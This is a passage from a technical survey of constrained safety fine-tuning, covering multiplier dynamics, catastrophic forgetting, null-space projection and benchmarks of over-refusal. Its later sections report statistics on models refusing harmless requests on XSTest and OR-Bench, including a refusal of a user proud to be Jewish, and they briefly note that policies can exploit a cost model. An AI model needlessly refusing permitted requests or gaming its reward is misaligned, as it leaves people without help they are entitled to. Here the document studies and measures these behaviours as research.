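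Normalizing first also carries a risk when the cost is a learned score. Girgis and colleagues used yes-or-no costs, so in a group without violations the cost doesn't vary and has no effect on training. With graded scores, a group of harmless answers whose costs range from −3.1 to −3.0 would have the same normalized spread as a group ranging from −3 to +5. Training would then push the harmless answers toward caution because of meaningless differences in score. Counting only positive costs before normalizing would avoid this.

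### Why the final model can differ from the average

Convergence proofs for standard primal-dual training often apply only to the average of all the policies in a run. Suppose a run alternates between a policy that answers everything, with a cost 2 above the limit, and one that refuses everything, with a cost 2 below it. Their average meets the limit and is moderately helpful, but using it would mean keeping both policies and choosing one at random for each prompt. Developers deploy a single model, usually the last one, which in this example is either harmful or useless. Averaging the two networks' parameters wouldn't reliably help, because the resulting network need not behave like a mixture of the two policies.

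*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses a game to explain the problem. One player changes $x$ to maximize the product $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If the players take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, they spiral away from the solution, and each step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by 64 percent in 100 steps.

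The paper's second example is closer to safety fine-tuning. A policy chooses between two responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the constraint allows the first at most 30 percent of the time. The reference model already chooses the first response exactly 30 percent of the time, and the KL weight is 0.05. The best policy is therefore the reference model, with a multiplier of 1, which makes the two responses equally attractive. But standard updates with large steps drive the policy away from this solution.

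The remedy is an optimistic update, which uses the trend so far to predict the next gradient. The practical version updates $\ln\lambda$ using $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient. If the gradient has fallen from 2 to 1.5, the update uses 1, so the penalty grows more slowly when the violation is already shrinking. Over a run, these corrected gradients add up to the ordinary running sum plus the latest gradient, apart from a constant. The method is in effect proportional-integral control of $\ln\lambda$ with equal weights on the two terms, so a different line of reasoning supports Stooke and colleagues' remedy.

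The paper proves that the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate when training can set the policy's probabilities freely. For neural networks, it proves only that the policy and multiplier end up near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors. The proof also assumes that every response keeps at least some minimum probability. When an overshoot has made useful answers extremely rare, that minimum is so small that the guarantee is of little use for predicting recovery in practice.

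The experiment started from Alpaca-7B and used the released Beaver reward and cost models. The researchers chose step sizes that would make standard training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. The optimistic method met the constraint and scored higher than the standard one on both reward and safety. This shows that the optimistic method can work with large step sizes, but not that standard training would fail at ordinary ones. The evaluation used the same learned scores as the training and didn't test unrelated skills.

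### Fixed weights as an alternative

A fixed weight on cost can't oscillate or accumulate errors. If a constrained run settles at some $\lambda$, training with that value from the start has the same ideal solution, but the value is hard to find. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest led to too much emphasis on helpfulness, and the three highest to too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved on Alpaca-7B less than Safe RLHF did.

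This is reasonable evidence for adapting the weight, but part of the advantage may come from normalization. The paper defines the fixed-weight score as $r - \nu c$, where $\nu$ is the weight, without dividing by $1 + \nu$. If the runs used that score with the ordinary KL penalty, a weight of 5 pulled the policy away from the reference model six times as hard as $\lambda = 5$ did in Safe RLHF.

The driving experiment is a cleaner comparison because its fixed and adaptive runs used the same training method. Girgis and colleagues tried only two settings of the fixed weights, equal and informed. Both left the model with a lower overall score than it had before reinforcement learning, whichever way they normalized. A longer search might have found a better setting.

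*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed weight that acts only during violations:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\left(J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\right)$$

The researchers add the usual KL penalty in training. Unlike an ordinary fixed weight, one that switches off at the limit can be too high without making the ideal policy overcautious. In the medicine example with a limit of 0, the correct multiplier is 2.0. A constant weight of 5 makes the policy refuse 94.5 percent of the time, whereas a weight of 5 that switches off at the limit makes it refuse 26 percent of the time, the same as the constrained solution. A fixed weight also bounds the damage from a limit that is too strict. With a limit of −0.9 and a weight of 3, the policy would refuse 57 percent of the time instead of 92 percent, but remain over the limit.

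In practice, noisy batches fall on either side of the limit, so the penalty switches on and off. A weight of 5 would have to be on in about 40 percent of batches to have the same average effect as a multiplier of 2. A very high weight would rarely be on but would dominate the update each time, much like the jumpy multiplier in Stooke and colleagues' experiments.

The paper proves that the optimum exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With a maximum of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. If rewards can be negative, the same argument requires a $\lambda$ twice as large, because violating the limit can raise the reward by as much as $2R_{\max}$. The experiments instead use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by trial, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays within the tolerance.

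In a comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the complete method to Safe RLHF, with win rates of 54 percent for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness. But the two methods use different cost models, so the win rates don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. The penalty looks like a workable alternative to an adaptive multiplier, but it isn't clear that it preserves more competence.

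The main argument for an adaptive multiplier is that a developer can set a limit on harm without first finding the right penalty weight, which depends on the scales of both scores and on how readily the policy can change. Testing each candidate weight may take a full training run. But adaptive training also has settings to tune, including the multiplier's starting value and step size, and a bad choice can do as much damage as a bad fixed weight.

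### Computing the multiplier in advance

A developer can estimate the multiplier before training, because the closed-form policy only reweights responses that the reference model already gives. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) samples $K$ responses to each of $N$ prompts from the reference model and scores them all. For any trial value of $\lambda$, the expected cost of the corresponding policy is approximately

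$$\hat{J}_C(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, c_{ik}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ik} = \exp\left(\frac{r_{ik} - \lambda c_{ik}}{\beta}\right)$$

This estimate never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the $\lambda$ at which the estimate equals the limit. If the reference model already meets the limit after being adjusted for reward alone, $\lambda = 0$. If the search reaches its upper bound, the developer learns, before changing the model, that the limit may be infeasible.

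LARA then uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose among the outputs of a frozen model. One-shot alignment methods calculate $\lambda$ the same way, then keep it fixed while fine-tuning the policy. This removes the feedback loop that causes overshoot and oscillation, but the calculation must match the training objective. In the medicine example at $\beta = 1$, the plain formula gives $\lambda = 2.0$ for a cost limit of 0, but training with that value under Safe RLHF's normalization would settle at an expected cost of 0.26.

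The estimate also depends on which responses are sampled from the reference model. Suppose the calibration set consists of many prompts like the medicine example, with eight sampled responses each. The reference model refuses 5 percent of the time, so about two thirds of the prompts have no refusal among their samples. The calculation can't shift probability to a response that wasn't sampled, so it needs a higher multiplier to compensate. The search returns about 2.8 instead of 2.0, and a policy trained with that value would refuse about half the time instead of 26 percent of the time. The bias disappears with enough samples per prompt, but rarer responses require many more samples.

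Latham and Moharrami, who also solve for the multiplier offline, point out a related weakness in the scores. The recorded comparisons may contain very little information about unusual responses, even if the reference model gives every response some probability. Their guarantee also doesn't extend to prompts from a different distribution, and the LARA paper warns that calibration may be sensitive to such a mismatch.

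Fine-tuning adds another source of error, because the network only approximates the closed-form policy and may produce low-scoring responses that were absent from the calibration samples. Stooke and colleagues note that even a multiplier that is correct at the end of training may be wrong for a partly trained policy. An adaptive rule would adjust $\lambda$ as the policy changes, whereas a precomputed $\lambda$ stays the same unless the developer measures the new policy's cost and recalculates it.

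## Protecting behavior that the safety data never exercises

Safety fine-tuning samples only some of the prompts or situations that a pretrained model can handle. Even with an accurate cost model and a steady multiplier, the training can damage skills that its samples never exercise, because those skills depend on the parameters it changes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### How an update spreads to other inputs

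Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose training takes one gradient step on a safety prompt that gives a layer the input $k_s$. If $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the step changes the matrix by

$$\Delta = -\alpha\, g\, k_s^{\top}$$

For any other input $k$, the layer's output then changes by

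$$\Delta k = -\alpha\, g\, (k_s^{\top} k)$$

The change to the other input's output is zero only if the two input vectors are orthogonal, meaning they have no overlap. If both vectors have length 1 and their overlap is 0.3, the other input receives 30 percent of the change made for the safety prompt. A question about killing a Linux process probably overlaps considerably with a question about killing a person. If the change makes the Linux answer worse, no later step corrects it, because the loss contains only the safety prompt.

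### Near and far states

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) showed how severe this forgetting can be when a policy has to reach the situations it is good at. The paper divides a task into near states, which the policy visits from the start, and far states, which it reaches only after learning to get past the near ones. While the policy learns in the near states, its behavior in the far states drifts, and it gets no experience there to correct the drift.

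One test used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The pretrained policy had learned to imitate a rule-based bot from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, and it never recovered.

In one experiment, a policy was pretrained on Room 7 and the rooms after it in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, then fine-tuned on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to rise again after about 20 million steps, when the policy started reaching Room 7, but it didn't return to the pretrained level. On a four-stage task for a simulated robot arm, a policy that had mastered the last two stages learned no faster than one trained from scratch.

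Two of the remedies they tested add the same penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

Kickstarting and behavioral cloning differ in the set of states $B$. Kickstarting uses states the current policy visits, while behavioral cloning uses states stored from pretraining. In NetHack, kickstarting worked best and raised the score to more than 10,000. But the policy still lost much of its ability to solve a puzzle level deep in the dungeon, because it didn't reach that level early in fine-tuning. Behavioral cloning preserved this skill by continuing to train it on recorded games.

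In the other two tasks, kickstarting failed completely. It held the policy to the pretrained model's behavior in near states, where that model had never trained and hadn't learned useful behavior. Behavioral cloning kept the Room 7 success rate stable and let the robot arm complete all four stages 80 percent of the time. A penalty therefore protects a skill reliably only if training computes it on inputs that use the skill.

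These experiments did not include a safety cost, and their networks had fewer than a billion parameters. A cost limit could make the problem worse by creating more far states. For example, a robot that stops early to avoid danger no longer practices the end of its task, and a chatbot that refuses the first step of a long programming job never generates the later steps. The problem is easier to avoid for single questions because a developer can put any prompt into the training set.

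### On-policy training and the distance moved

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. These runs left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks only by losing a substantial part of the old skills.

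Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model, which they measured as the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58 percent for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

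Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model because it is on-policy, meaning it learns from responses the current model generates. It can only reweight answers the model already gives, while supervised training may train the model on answers it would almost never have written. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. They also tested whether learning from mistakes explained the difference. A model trained only on its own correct answers retained as much as one that also learned from its wrong answers, so the source of the responses seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

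Safe RLHF also trains on the policy's own responses. On this evidence, a cost constraint is harmful mainly when it forces the policy far from the reference model. In the medicine example, with $\beta = 1$, the forward divergence is 0.007 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.8 at $\lambda = 5$, so the same constraint could cause almost no forgetting at the lower multiplier and a lot at the higher one. The proof that training converges to the closest successful policy doesn't cover graded costs, which keep rewarding extra caution in harmless answers.

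However, on-policy training isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge policies learned from their own play and still lost their skills, probably because they had to change so much in the near states. Shenfeld and colleagues studied models of up to 7 billion parameters but did not study safety training, and they have no explanation for why a larger divergence on one task disrupts others.

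### Mixing in ordinary data

The most direct protection is to keep training on the behavior that should survive. Safe RLHF did this by adding a supervised loss on Alpaca's original instruction data:

$$-w\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{instruction}}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The weight $w$ was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Each time the probability of a recorded answer halves, its loss rises by $0.69w$. The loss has no upper limit, so the penalty keeps growing as the policy becomes less likely to give the recorded answers.

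Adding a loss that trains the model to imitate recorded answers protects only the skills that those answers exercise. Dai and colleagues didn't test unrelated skills, so their results don't show how well the extra loss worked or whether reducing its weight did any harm. If the recorded answers are worse than the model's own, imitating them makes the model worse. A developer can avoid this by sampling the answers from the reference model.

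Mixing general data into safety training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its other abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares several safety methods, including two that mix in a large amount of general data, BFPO and W-DOOR. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 74.8 percent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. It solved 74.6 percent after BFPO, but only 37.2 percent after W-DOOR. The two methods differ in much more than their data, so the comparison doesn't show why their results differ.

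### What a KL penalty covers

A KL penalty needs no recorded answers, but training normally computes it only on the prompts it samples. The penalty is also usually the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the new policy's responses, so a good answer that the policy has stopped giving has no weight in it.

In the earlier example of ten equally likely good answers, the reverse divergence levels off at 2.3 as the policy concentrates on one of them. The forward divergence keeps growing. It is 3.8 when the other nine answers have a combined probability of 1 percent, and 12.1 when that probability is one in a million.

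In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this weakness in mathematics training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training with a KL penalty toward that best version. Without the penalty, accuracy fell immediately, although the training reward kept rising. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Larger weights reduced the reverse divergence sharply but the forward divergence much less, as would be expected if the model was abandoning some of its valid solution methods.

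These runs don't show how often safety fine-tuning fails this way, because they had no cost model and their reward came from checking final answers. But the reverse divergence limits a collapse into refusal, like the one in the medicine example, just as weakly.

ARMOR adds a correct solution from the reference model to every group of sampled responses and changes the objective to optimize a mixture of the policy and the reference model. After further training with both changes, AIME24 accuracy rose from 37.1 to 43.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 37.0 to 48.1 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base. Qwen3-8B-Base also improved from 65.6 to 68.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. When Huang and colleagues combined ARMOR with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, scores on general tests fell by 1 to 2 points. In mathematics, a program can confirm that an added solution is correct.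 A safety team would need a similarly reliable way to recognize answers that are both helpful and harmless, and a learned reward or cost model may not provide it.

Even a KL penalty on safety prompts gives other skills some indirect protection. When Niu and colleagues trained models for safety using GRPO without a KL penalty, the models became much safer but lost considerable general ability, so on-policy safety training can cause substantial forgetting. With the penalty, the models kept most of their general ability but lost much of the safety improvement. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a smaller divergence on the training task is associated with less forgetting elsewhere. The comparison covered only one penalty setting, so a weaker penalty might have given a better balance.

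### Null-space projection

Niu and colleagues' own method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), removes the part of each safety update that would affect a stored set of ordinary inputs. They run the original model on general tasks and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

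The layer therefore gives exactly the same outputs on those inputs as before. If every updated layer meets this condition, the whole network's outputs on those inputs also stay the same, since each layer passes the same values to the next.

To find such an update, the method computes the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

$$\|K^{\top}u\|^2 = u^{\top}KK^{\top}u = 0$$

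so $u$ is orthogonal to every stored input. Let $\hat{U}$ contain all such eigenvectors as columns, and let $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. Then $PK = 0$. Replacing the safety gradient $G$ with $GP$ gives an update that leaves the stored outputs unchanged. The projected update still points in a direction that improves the safety objective, unless the projection removes it entirely.

The protection extends to any new input that is a weighted sum of stored ones. It doesn't cover the part of an input that points in a new direction, so a skill that uses very different internal features can still change.

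In real models, hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. NSPO therefore keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to a threshold $\tau$ of 0.0005. The stored outputs can then change slightly, within the bound

$$\|\Delta K\|_F^2 \le \tau\, \|\Delta\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps. An optimizer such as Adam rescales each entry separately, which can push the update back into protected directions unless the developer projects the final update as well.

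Niu and colleagues built $K$ from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks. They then trained two models on about 11,000 safety prompts, without a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety benchmarks, followed by scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Model and training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
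|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 |
| with Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 44.8 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| with BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 78.3 | 28.1 | 13.1 |
| with NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 |
| with Safe RLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 75.3 | 44.6 | 21.8 |
| with BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 24.4 |
| with NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 |

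NSPO made both models much safer with almost no loss on the seven capability benchmarks. The largest drop was 2.9 points, in Llama's rating for following instructions. The Safe RLHF runs are a poor baseline. They made both models more vulnerable on HarmBench as well as less capable, so something other than excessive caution must have gone wrong.

The capability tests also favor NSPO somewhat, because the stored mathematics examples came from GSM8K and the programming examples were similar in kind to those in LiveCodeBench. Scores on broader knowledge tests dropped by at most 0.7 points. The reported benchmarks don't test over-refusal, or skills as far from the stored examples as translating Finnish.

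Storing more examples protects more behavior but leaves fewer update directions for learning safety. When Niu and colleagues went from 500 to 2,000 stored examples, general ability improved and safety got worse. A harmful chemistry request shares many internal features with a legitimate one, so protecting all of chemistry could block the update that teaches the model to refuse the harmful one.

### Steering a frozen generator

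Another approach leaves the pretrained parameters alone. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, apply it to robot policies that turn random noise into movements. The pretrained generator normally receives noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution. They train a small network $f$ that shifts this noise according to the robot's state $s$:

$$w = \epsilon + f(s, \epsilon), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\|f(s,\epsilon)\|^2\right] \le \delta$$

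The generator then turns $w$ into a movement. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit $\delta$ on the average size of the shift, which restricts distance from the original behavior rather than safety costs. For small, smooth shifts, half the average squared size approximates the KL divergence between the shifted and original noise.

The researchers trained $f$ in simulation and tested it on a real robot arm. Successes at picking up and placing a cube rose from 18 to 33 out of 40 attempts. Successes at hanging up a mug rose from 11 to 17 out of 20, but chance could explain that difference.

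Setting $f$ to zero restores the original policy, but behavior can deteriorate while the steering is on. In a simulated task with four equally good destinations, the original policy visited all four. With $\delta = 0.01$, the steered policy still reached several, but with $\delta = 0.1$ it always went to the same one. Simsir and Oguz used $\delta = 0.35$ in most of their other experiments, where they cared more about success than variety. A suitable $\delta$ therefore depends on the task and on which behavior the developer wants to preserve.

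Adding a safety cost would require a second constraint, which the experiments didn't test. The method also can't add abilities. If the frozen generator never produces a safe recovery movement from plausible noise, a small shift won't create one.

### Meeting cost limits while retaining skills

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, treat retention as a constraint of its own. While a policy learns a new task, its expected reward on each earlier task $i$ may fall by at most $\varepsilon$, and its costs must stay within their limits:

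$$J_R^{(i)}(\pi) \ge J_R^{(i)}(\pi_i^*) - \varepsilon, \qquad J_C^{(i)}(\pi) \le d_i$$

Here $\pi_i^*$ is the best policy found for task $i$. This adds the term for prior competence that the ordinary constrained objective lacks. None of the tested algorithms enforces it directly, but several target parts of it.

In one benchmark, a simulated running robot must stay below a speed limit as it loses and regains its legs. In another, a robot arm must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. Forgetting is how much performance the robot loses between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what it had gained by training. The arm's forgetting score uses its success rate. The table gives average reward or success, forgetting and total cost over five random seeds.

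| Method | Running robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety constraint | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,368 | 89% / 0.44 / 112,210 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,554 / 0.28 / 831 | 12% / 0.03 / 55,758 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 1,488 / 0.24 / 577 | 1% / −0.62 / 18,057 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 85% / 0.56 / 68,818 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,423 | 88% / 0.37 / 130,253 |
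| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 14% / 0.07 / 25,014 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the parameters that most affected the policy's behavior on earlier tasks. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the cost limit into each policy update.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget more, but their conclusion rests mostly on CPO, which uses a different algorithm from PPO. The two multiplier methods forgot about as much as unconstrained PPO on the running robot, and slightly less in a similar test with a four-legged robot. These results don't suggest that a cost constraint by itself causes much additional forgetting.

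The arm's low forgetting scores are misleading because a robot that never learned to close the faucet has little to forget. Safe EWC kept safety costs low but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO. A fully tipped mug adds a safety cost of 90 at every step, for which Safe EWC subtracts 450 points from the reward. This penalty probably made avoiding the mug far more important than doing the task.

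The robots also lost safe behavior they had learned. The mug and its safety cost stayed the same, but CPO's costs still jumped when the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task, even the second time it was given the button task.

### Later fine-tuning and the cost of staying close

Chatbots can lose safety training in the same way when a developer later fine-tunes them for another purpose. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore argue that safety training should prepare for such changes. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), assumes that later training may replace the policy $\pi$ with any policy $q$ within a certain KL divergence. It maximizes the reward under the worst such $q$. Leaving aside the usual KL penalty toward the reference model, the practical objective for each prompt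 is

$$-\eta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\exp\left(-r(x,y)/\eta\right)\right]$$

A small $\eta$ gives low-reward responses more weight, and a very large one recovers the ordinary average. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 on 95 percent of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95. At $\eta = 0.2$, however, the first policy's robust score is still 0.9, while the second's drops to 0.58 because a small change in the policy could make its bad responses common.

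The researchers trained models for safety on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with a helpfulness reward on the harmless ones to discourage over-refusal. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions or grade-school mathematics. Models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety than those trained with GRPO and learned the mathematics task about as well. Mixing newly generated responses to 5 percent of the safety prompts into the later training data preserved even more safety.

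In a separate ablation, Sabbaghi and colleagues varied how far safety training with FRPO could move the policy from its reference model. Among settings that preserved helpfulness and the variety of responses, a smaller $\beta$, and so a larger divergence, left the models safer after later fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a tight KL penalty leaves too little room to find a policy whose safety survives further changes. Safety training that stays very close to the reference model may therefore preserve that model's skills but make the new safety behavior easier to erase.

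The ablation used an objective designed to find robust policies, so it doesn't show that distance alone makes safety durable. Given the same freedom, a policy trained with an ordinary constrained objective might learn to exploit the cost model. The ablation also increased distance only within a range where helpfulness had not yet suffered. A developer could look for that range by testing skills directly as $\beta$ decreases, instead of assuming that the smallest divergence is best.

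FRPO can also protect skills other than safety if developers use it when they first train those skills. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO, and both methods reached 73.0 percent on a set of 500 problems. After fine-tuning on programming, the GRPO model scored 42.3 percent on mathematics and the best FRPO model scored 64.5 percent. Their programming scores were nearly equal. The experiment didn't test whether mathematical skill trained with FRPO would survive safety fine-tuning.

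## Measuring what was lost and finding the cause

To find out what a model lost during safety fine-tuning, a developer has to run the same tests on the reference model and the fine-tuned model, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The tests must cover more than the safety data, because losses outside that data can go unnoticed.

### What to record

The developer should take most of these measurements before the run and at several points during it:

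| Measurement | How to take it | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost | As two separate averages for each type of prompt | Usefulness given up for unnecessary caution |
| Multiplier $\lambda$ | After every update, with the distance from the limit | A penalty that starts too high, swings or never stops rising |
| KL divergence | In both directions, on safety prompts, ordinary questions and unrelated tasks | Drift outside the safety data, or good answers that the policy has dropped |
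| Refusals | Full and partial, on harmless and harmful requests separately | Over-refusal |
| Unrelated skills | Tests of mathematics, programming, translation and so on | Forgetting |
| Variety | Distinct answers among, say, 20 responses to the same prompt | Collapse onto stock answers |
| Robot performance | Task success, cost, and success without a violation | Safety through inaction |

For robots, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also recommends tracking the worst violation, the total excess cost during training, and how often a safety filter overrides the policy. Frequent overrides mean the filter provides much of the safety. Some methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network can penalize safe states near hazards too heavily, which an average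 of $\lambda$ would hide.

### Why the training scores miss the loss

The combined training score depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the policy, so it can rise while the policy stays the same. For example, a response with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 scores 3 at $\lambda = 2$ and 9 at $\lambda = 8$.

Separate curves for reward and cost avoid this problem, but they are still averages, so they can hide a large loss on a few prompts. Suppose the reward rises by 0.2 on 95 percent of prompts and falls by 2 on the other 5 percent because the model now refuses them. The average reward still rises by 0.09. The curves also include the errors of the learned scores and don't measure skills that the training prompts don't use.

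A separate safety classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 doesn't detect needless refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that these refusals contain no harmful content, so the classifier correctly labels them safe. The paper instead searches responses for typical refusal phrases, which works for models with a standard way of refusing but can miss unusual wording.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

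*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. It has 25 questions of each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. It also contains harmful versions of these questions with minimal changes, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. A model that avoids over-refusal by answering everything fails on the harmful versions.

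Röttger and colleagues labeled the responses by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A reply that objects to "killing time" and then suggests ways to pass the time counts as a partial refusal. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6 percent. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals to 14 percent without changing the model's parameters. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 percent of the harmless questions overall, but 52 percent of the privacy questions about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models overreact to particular words and phrases.

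OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, is much larger and was built mostly automatically. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky, and other models filtered out those that remained harmful. The benchmark has about 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000 that strong models of the time often refused. Because models did the filtering, some prompts labeled harmless may still be harmful.

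*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran both tests on commercial models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models classified it as one.

| Model | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on the hard OR-Bench subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
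| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |

On XSTest, 0.4 percent is one question, so scores on it now barely distinguish these models, though scores on the hard OR-Bench prompts still do. For Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked another 1.2 percent of the XSTest prompts and 17.4 percent of the OR-Bench ones. Users see these blocks as refusals too, but only refusals the model wrote can reflect damage to the policy. The developers haven't said enough about their training to connect any of these figures with constrained optimization.

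OR-Bench and XSTest may also measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh prompts, ranked models much as OR-Bench did (a rank correlation of 0.779) but showed a weak negative relationship with XSTest. It also found that models with better safety scores refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas had found almost no relationship between over-refusal and harmful answers. The two comparisons used different models and prompts, and the audit used an ordinary correlation, which a few extreme models can dominate. Neither result predicts what a particular training run will do, so a developer needs to plot the rates of over-refusal and harmful answers for the same model during training.

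Overall rates can also hide which prompts are refused most often. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, but 16.32 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused a message from a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Two judge models gave similar over-refusal rates but disagreed considerably about harmful answers, so the comparison of harmful answers is less certain.

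### Training a model to explore before it answers

In June 2026, Kim and Kumar proposed SEAR, a method for reducing over-refusal, in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They argue that models often decide to refuse before working out what a request means. SEAR rewards the model's reasoning and answer separately. On harmful prompts, it rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, it rewards the whole response for helpfulness.

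Separating the rewards was essential. When Kim and Kumar gave the sum of both rewards to every token, the reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. With separate rewards, the reasoning explored harmful possibilities but did not keep growing more harmful, and the answers stayed safe.

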